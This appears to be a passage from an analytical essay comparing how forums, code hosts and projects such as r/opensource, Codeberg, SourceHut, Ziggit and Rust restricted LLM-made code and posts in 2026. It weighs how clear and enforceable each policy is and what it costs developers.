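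The English rule seems the most likely to have changed, since a moderator and many supporters of the AI ban had objected to it. r/opensource also had an example to follow in r/fossdroid, a subreddit for free Android apps. Langner reports that r/fossdroid had copied r/opensource's rules word for word soon after the announcement, changing only the forum's name. By 26 October its moderators had crossed out the language rule and written instead that the issue was only AI, not anyone's language or origin, and that people could use classical machine translation but not an LLM.

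That is a clear improvement for a Korean developer who speaks no English, because it offers a permitted way to take part. It doesn't make the moderators' task much easier, because they now have to tell one kind of machine translation from another, and the difference may not show in the text. Langner doubts whether even DeepL and Google Translate, which both rely on neural networks, still count as classical. Unless the moderators published a list, a developer who wanted to obey the rule would have to guess which tools it allowed.

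r/fossdroid's moderators also said in the comments that nine out of ten new posts were AI slop and that they sorted everything by hand. If that is even roughly right, it's easy to see why they wanted blunt rules. It is a moderator's estimate for a forum about Android apps, though, and may not hold for r/opensource. The same moderators said that r/fossdroid had never allowed AI, so a ban had evidently not stopped people from posting it there, and volunteers still had to look at each post before they could remove it.

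## How other programming communities restricted AI-made work in 2026

r/opensource was not the first programming community to restrict AI-made work in 2026, but the earlier restrictions covered different things. Suppose a developer has had an LLM write most of a calendar program. One community might stop the developer from starting a conversation about LLMs, another from announcing the program, and another from keeping its code on the community's servers. A software project might also refuse the developer's LLM-written changes to its own code. The cost to the developer ranges from having a conversation somewhere else to spending days moving a project.

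### r/programming's trial ban on LLM content

r/programming, with 6.9 million members, is Reddit's largest programming forum. At the start of April 2026 its moderators announced a temporary ban on content about LLMs. Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content related to* reports that they planned to run it for two to four weeks, see how it affected the community, and decide whether to make it permanent.

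The forum had already banned posts that LLMs wrote. The trial extended the ban to posts about LLMs, even those written entirely by people. Moderators barred news of new models, guides to building or modifying one, and questions about whether AI would take programmers' jobs. They still allowed technical explanations of machine learning.

A ban on a subject is much easier to apply than a ban on a tool, because a moderator can usually see from the title that a post is about a new model but would have to guess how the author wrote it. Some cases would still have been doubtful, such as a technical explanation of how an LLM predicts the next word.

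A Tom's Hardware reader who had moderated several forums thought r/programming had filled up with general technology news, which people could post in plenty of other subreddits. That explains the r/programming ban better than the site's own interpretation, which was a "long-overdue cleanse" of a forum that beginners had overrun. The rule would have removed an expert's review of a new model and kept a beginner's question about sorting a list.

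Tom's Hardware mentions no vote beforehand and no penalty for people who broke the rule, so moderators presumably just removed their posts. Some commenters thought the announcement was an April Fool's joke. But the trial at least let members see the forum without LLM posts before the moderators decided on a permanent rule, and it made it easy for the moderators to back out. Rules about the quality of posts reportedly replaced the trial.

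The restriction had little effect on most people. Someone who wanted to talk about a new model in April could use another subreddit or wait a few weeks. It affected developers of LLM tools more, because articles about their tools would probably have counted as LLM content.

### Announcements on the GNOME and Zig forums

GNOME is one of the most widely used Linux desktops. In July 2026, the moderators of GNOME's Discourse forum adopted a policy from the subreddit r/gnome. They remove topics written entirely by an LLM and topics announcing projects written entirely by an LLM. The policy sets no further penalty for the author.

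The moderators' stated reason was that such posts attract negative reactions and lead to "distracting and unproductive arguments". They didn't claim that the programs were bad. The reason is practical, but it means a developer can lose the chance to announce a program because other people would be unpleasant about it. The moderators could have removed the unpleasant replies instead, though that would have been more work if one announcement drew 50.

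The word "entirely" makes the rule very narrow. The developer of the calendar program could announce it on GNOME's forum, since an LLM wrote most of the code but not all of it. Even someone who had an LLM write a whole program could rewrite one function and claim to comply. The policy will therefore mostly affect people who say openly that an LLM did everything. It's also much more lenient than r/opensource's rules toward a Korean developer who drafts an announcement and has an LLM translate it, since they can reasonably say that the LLM didn't write the entire topic.

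Ziggit, a forum for the programming language Zig, lets people show off AI-assisted projects if they label them. Ziggit's *AI/LLM Policy Updates* requires authors to disclose that a project uses AI and tag the post "llm". They add the tag "llm-deps" if they know their program relies on other people's AI-assisted code. Regular members can add a missing tag, and anyone who doesn't want to see these posts can mute the tags. The moderators still disallow projects they judge to be slop or vibe-coded, and ask members to flag them.

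Muting deals with the arguments that bothered GNOME's moderators, because the people most likely to complain about an AI-assisted project never have to see it. Tags also give developers less reason to hide their use of an LLM, since admitting it on Ziggit loses them only the readers who have muted the tag, while on r/opensource it could get the post removed. Some authors will leave the tag off, and moderators still have to decide what counts as slop, but the muting itself takes no work from them. r/opensource could have tried something similar, since Reddit also lets moderators create labels for posts.

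### Codeberg's vote on AI-made projects

A code host stores a project's source code and its history, usually along with bug reports and discussions. Many hosts also offer continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests a program after each change. Developers use their code host every working day, while they may visit a forum once a year to announce a release.

Codeberg is a non-profit alternative to GitHub that a German association runs on donations. In July 2026 the association's members voted on two motions about AI. One committed Codeberg never to train AI models on its users' code or data, though OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026) says Codeberg was never likely to do so. The other, more controversial motion changed the terms of use to keep out vibe-coded projects, and passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions.

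Of the Codeberg members who voted for or against the change, 71 percent supported it. Only about half of the active members took part, so roughly 35 percent of active members voted for it. Users who keep code on Codeberg without belonging to the association had no vote. Holwerda (2026), in *Codeberg's programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects*, wrongly describes the result as more than 70 percent of Codeberg's members voting for a complete ban. The change doesn't ban AI coding assistants, as one of Holwerda's readers pointed out.

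Codeberg's new clause forbids projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. Borisov's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* quotes the clause's two reasons, that the copyright status of such projects is unclear and that they have few safeguards against harmful code. Borisov notes that the wording makes no exception for AI-written code that a person has since reviewed. Codeberg also hasn't explained how it will decide whether an LLM wrote most of a project.

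The day after voting closed, Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (FLOSS is free/libre and open-source software) gave a longer list of reasons, many of them about money. A type of storage drive that Codeberg bought for €700 some years ago now costs €3,700, so a €10,000 donation that would have bought 14 drives then would buy two today. Codeberg also complains that some projects with one developer and almost no users take up at least as much storage and CI time as some of its largest community projects.

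Those projects are a good reason for some kind of limit. The other problems on Codeberg's list are a weaker argument for this particular rule. AI companies' crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, slow the site down by requesting every page of every project, including old versions of files that never changed. They will keep doing this no matter how few vibe-coded projects Codeberg hosts. Codeberg may need fewer drives under the rule, but the rule won't lower their price.

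Codeberg also argues that LLMs weaken collaboration by encouraging people to generate a new program for a single use when they could have improved an existing one. This leaves fewer people working on shared software and more programs that nobody maintains. It also describes a loss of trust, in which some people are accused of using an LLM for work they wrote themselves, while others tell their LLMs to hide the signs of AI use.

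### How Codeberg plans to apply the rule

Codeberg promised not to delete projects en masse or spend much effort scanning for AI-written code. It published informal guidelines that are more lenient than the clause:

| Probably unaffected | Discouraged but probably tolerated | Possibly no longer welcome |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with an active community that maintains them | Side projects and experiments that use few resources | Projects that AI agents create by themselves |
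| Projects with a long history before LLMs | Scripts and specialised tools that would never have found a community anyway | Projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of LLMs |
| Projects that accepted some LLM-written changes from contributors | | Projects that use far more storage or CI time than their developers' own work could explain |

Codeberg adds that projects closely tied to LLMs, such as LLM-written tools for using LLMs, may no longer be welcome either. A hand-written MCP program might also count, although the clause itself covers only AI-written code.

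The clause depends on who wrote the code, while the guidelines depend mostly on a project's community, history and use of resources. The clause would forbid a popular photo organiser with 20 maintainers if LLMs had written 60 percent of its code. Under the guidelines, the same project would count both as probably safe, because of its community, and as possibly unwelcome, because of its heavy use of LLMs. Its maintainers couldn't tell from Codeberg's pages whether they should look for another host.

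### Ronacher's criticism and the supporters' reply

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, published a short criticism, *Codeberg Divides* (2026), two days after the vote closed. He accepts that Codeberg may run its platform as it likes, but doesn't think a majority vote makes a decision good, "particularly for the people already depending on the platform". He wants a code host to be predictable and reasonably neutral towards the open-source software on it, and thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse at this than a corporation.

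Ronacher also finds "mostly" too vague, and could not say what percentage of the code in several recent projects came from an LLM. This is a serious problem for the clause. If someone asks an LLM for a function, rewrites half of it, and later has the LLM reorganise the whole file, there's no obvious way to divide the result between them. Ronacher expects people who use LLMs but also care about their code to leave.

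Ronacher proposes a clearer rule. He argues that if Codeberg wants no LLM involvement at all, it should say so, and if it objects to spam and excessive use of resources, it should write rules about those. Resource limits would suit the complaint about storage and CI well, because Codeberg could measure how many gigabytes and minutes of testing a project used, and the limits would apply equally to wasteful projects written by hand. They would do nothing about the decline in collaboration, since a vibe-coded program that nobody else will ever look at may take up hardly any space.

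The blogger マリウス had left GitHub partly because it gave Microsoft, its owner, too much power over other people's projects. In *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, マリウス objected to Codeberg's remarks about developers who work alone, because most free software has only one developer. The figures on single maintainers support that claim. But Codeberg was complaining about lone developers whose projects use as many resources as those of large teams, and its guidelines tolerate small solo projects.

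Codeberg's supporters mostly defended the vagueness. In the Ziggit discussion *Codeberg new LLM policy*, a member of the association admitted that Codeberg couldn't catch every vibe-coded project, but still valued the rule as a signal that such projects weren't welcome. The member expected users to report the worst cases. Another commenter thought the rule gave Codeberg a reason to remove projects that were overloading its servers. A third said that people who can afford an LLM can afford to rent a server and run Forgejo, the free software Codeberg runs on.

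It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* also backed the decision, arguing that a growing non-profit can't risk going over its budget. It treated Linux as a different case because the kernel's many reviewers tend to catch bad AI-generated patches quickly.

The supporters are probably right that a vague rule will deter many people with almost no effort from the moderators, but it's likely to deter the wrong ones. A conscientious developer who has used an LLM for half of a project will read the clause, worry about it and perhaps leave, while someone who uploads a new generated program every week probably won't read the terms at all. Ronacher's prediction about the middle therefore seems sound, though nobody has counted how many people left.

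Projects are known to have both left and joined Codeberg. In August the web browser Helium removed its copies from the site, according to *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (Sudhanshu K, 2026). These were only duplicates of code that Helium keeps elsewhere, and Codeberg had also banned cryptocurrency projects, so AI may not have been the main reason. Users of the programming language Haskell set up a shared home on Codeberg because they found GitHub increasingly unstable. GHCup, a program that installs Haskell's tools, moved there. The announcement, *Haskell on Codeberg*, warned that the policy on LLMs made Codeberg unsuitable for some projects.

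### SourceHut's stricter terms

About a month after Codeberg's vote, SourceHut, a small code host that charges many of its users, adopted a rule close to the harsher one Ronacher had suggested. Its founder, Drew DeVault, also created Hare, the programming language whose community bans LLMs. DeVault announced the change on 27 August 2026, a week after asking SourceHut's users about limiting or prohibiting LLMs. SourceHut reports that users broadly supported restrictions, but says its staff made the decision.

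The new terms prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs". This covers code, artwork, fault reports and emails, and it also covers software with generative AI features. It is nearly as broad as the r/opensource ban, but DeVault explained it with examples:

- A developer may keep a copy of the Linux kernel on SourceHut and prepare changes to it there, because the AI-assisted code in the rest of the kernel isn't the developer's original content.
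- A group that looks after one part of the kernel may work on SourceHut if its own policy on LLMs is compatible with the terms.
- The Linux project as a whole could not use SourceHut as its main host.
- A developer may privately ask an LLM questions or have it review code for security flaws, as long as the developer then writes the code. SourceHut discourages this but doesn't forbid it.

These examples answer the question that became the top comment on r/opensource two months later. They make clear that Linux is turned away and why, though a reader may find that decision odd. They also cover developers who only use an LLM to look for bugs, a case one user asked Wolvereness about.

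DeVault mentioned the same strain on servers as Codeberg, but wrote that the reasons were "more about politics and ethics than anything else". SourceHut acknowledges that LLMs find real bugs and have made open-source software more robust. But it objects to AI companies using open-source code without honouring its licences, to AI's effects on workers, and above all to its effects on the climate. It expects planned AI data centres to need about as much electricity as India.

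The climate argument doesn't fit the rule very well. A developer who moves to GitHub and keeps using the same LLM causes the same emissions as before. The terms also allow developers to use an LLM all day to review code on SourceHut, which causes emissions too. DeVault would answer that people who run institutions should use them to resist a harmful technology. The rule's value would then lie in its influence on others. That influence may be small, but DeVault's announcement began by mentioning Codeberg's decision, so hosts evidently notice what other hosts decide.

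### Enforcement and departures at SourceHut

The terms took effect for new projects on 10 September, two weeks after the announcement. Existing projects with AI-assisted code may stay if they stop adding more. SourceHut won't use automated detectors or search for hidden AI use. It relies on users to be honest, as it already does when people ask for free service because they can't afford to pay. It will suspend the accounts of people it discovers lying. It also promised to act against anyone who harasses users over their past use of AI.

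Developers who want to keep using LLMs have to leave SourceHut, but there is no fixed deadline. SourceHut offers a tool for exporting their data, suggests other hosts, including GitHub, and invites anyone who needs more time to ask. It will also consider exceptions, whereas r/opensource may permanently ban people who ask for one.

The generous timetable matters because leaving can cost money. SourceHut's terms in the spring gave no refunds for partial service. A developer who paid for a year of service in August and left in September would lose most of the fee, but might be able to arrange to stay until the year ended.

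Tim Hårek, a user who had recommended SourceHut for years, decided to leave. In *Goodbye SourceHut*, Hårek describes using LLMs for tedious coding work, for proofreading and for planning migrations. The terms still allowed some of this, but Hårek didn't want to "second-guess where the line is" with every change. This is one person's decision, but it counts against Ronacher's idea that a harsher rule would be clearer. SourceHut's rule is about as harsh as such rules get, and a careful user who had read it still expected to be unsure what it allowed, because the line between an LLM advising on code and writing it can be unclear.

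SourceHut doesn't seem to have changed its position. In mid-November its front page still showed the August announcement as the latest blog post and advertised "no AI features whatsoever".

### Contributing code to Rust

A project can also restrict what outsiders contribute to its code, as the Linux kernel does. The programming language Rust adopted an LLM policy for its main code repository in August 2026. Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) admits that reviewers had enforced unpublished rules inconsistently and in practice accepted anything that wasn't "obviously horrible". The new policy is much stricter, but not a complete ban. Rust has no single leader who could impose one, so its developers had to find a policy they could agree on.

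The post describes a choice between an unofficial list of moderation notes and "something we stand by publicly". r/opensource's moderators were taking the unofficial approach in October, with exceptions that appeared only in comment threads.

A developer whose change the Rust project rejects loses the hours spent on it. They can still use Rust, and its licence allows anyone to keep a modified copy. But if the change fixed a fault they run into every day, they would have to reapply the fix to each new version of Rust to keep that copy up to date.

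### The restrictions compared with r/opensource's

| Community | What it restricts | Test | Consequence | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/programming, April trial | Discussion | The post is about LLMs | Presumably removal | Moderators |
| GNOME's forum | Discussion and announcements | An LLM wrote the whole topic or project | Removal | Moderators, who copied r/gnome |
| Ziggit | Announcements | Moderators judge the project to be slop or vibe-coded | Not allowed; other AI-assisted projects need a tag | Moderators |
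| Codeberg | Hosting | AI tools wrote most of the code | The project may have to move | Members, by vote |
| SourceHut | Hosting | The author used an LLM to make the content, or the software helps people use LLMs | The project has to move; suspension for lying | Staff, after a public discussion |
| r/opensource | Announcements, and posts or comments with LLM output | The project "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI" | Removal; permanent ban for seeking an exception or posting LLM output | One moderator, apparently without the whole team's agreement |

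r/opensource's wording is closest to SourceHut's, but the two affect developers very differently. Leaving a host is more trouble at first. Git keeps a full copy of the code on the developer's own computer, so the code itself is safe, but the developer has to move the fault reports, set up CI again and tell users about the new address. For a small project this might take a weekend, and afterwards the new host does the same job as the old one.

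Developers banned from r/opensource don't have to move anything, but they can't quickly replace several hundred thousand potential readers, and the new forums that accept AI projects had only just opened. This hardly matters for an established program with its own users, but for an unknown one, losing the chance to announce itself there could do more lasting harm than having to change hosts.

Codeberg and r/opensource also both consider whether a project has a community. At Codeberg, an active community counts in favour of a project with LLM-written code and may be enough for Codeberg to allow it. On r/opensource, the community is a separate requirement, so a project that breaks the AI rule isn't allowed even if it has 20 active maintainers, and a project made without AI can still be rejected if it has fewer than three contributors.
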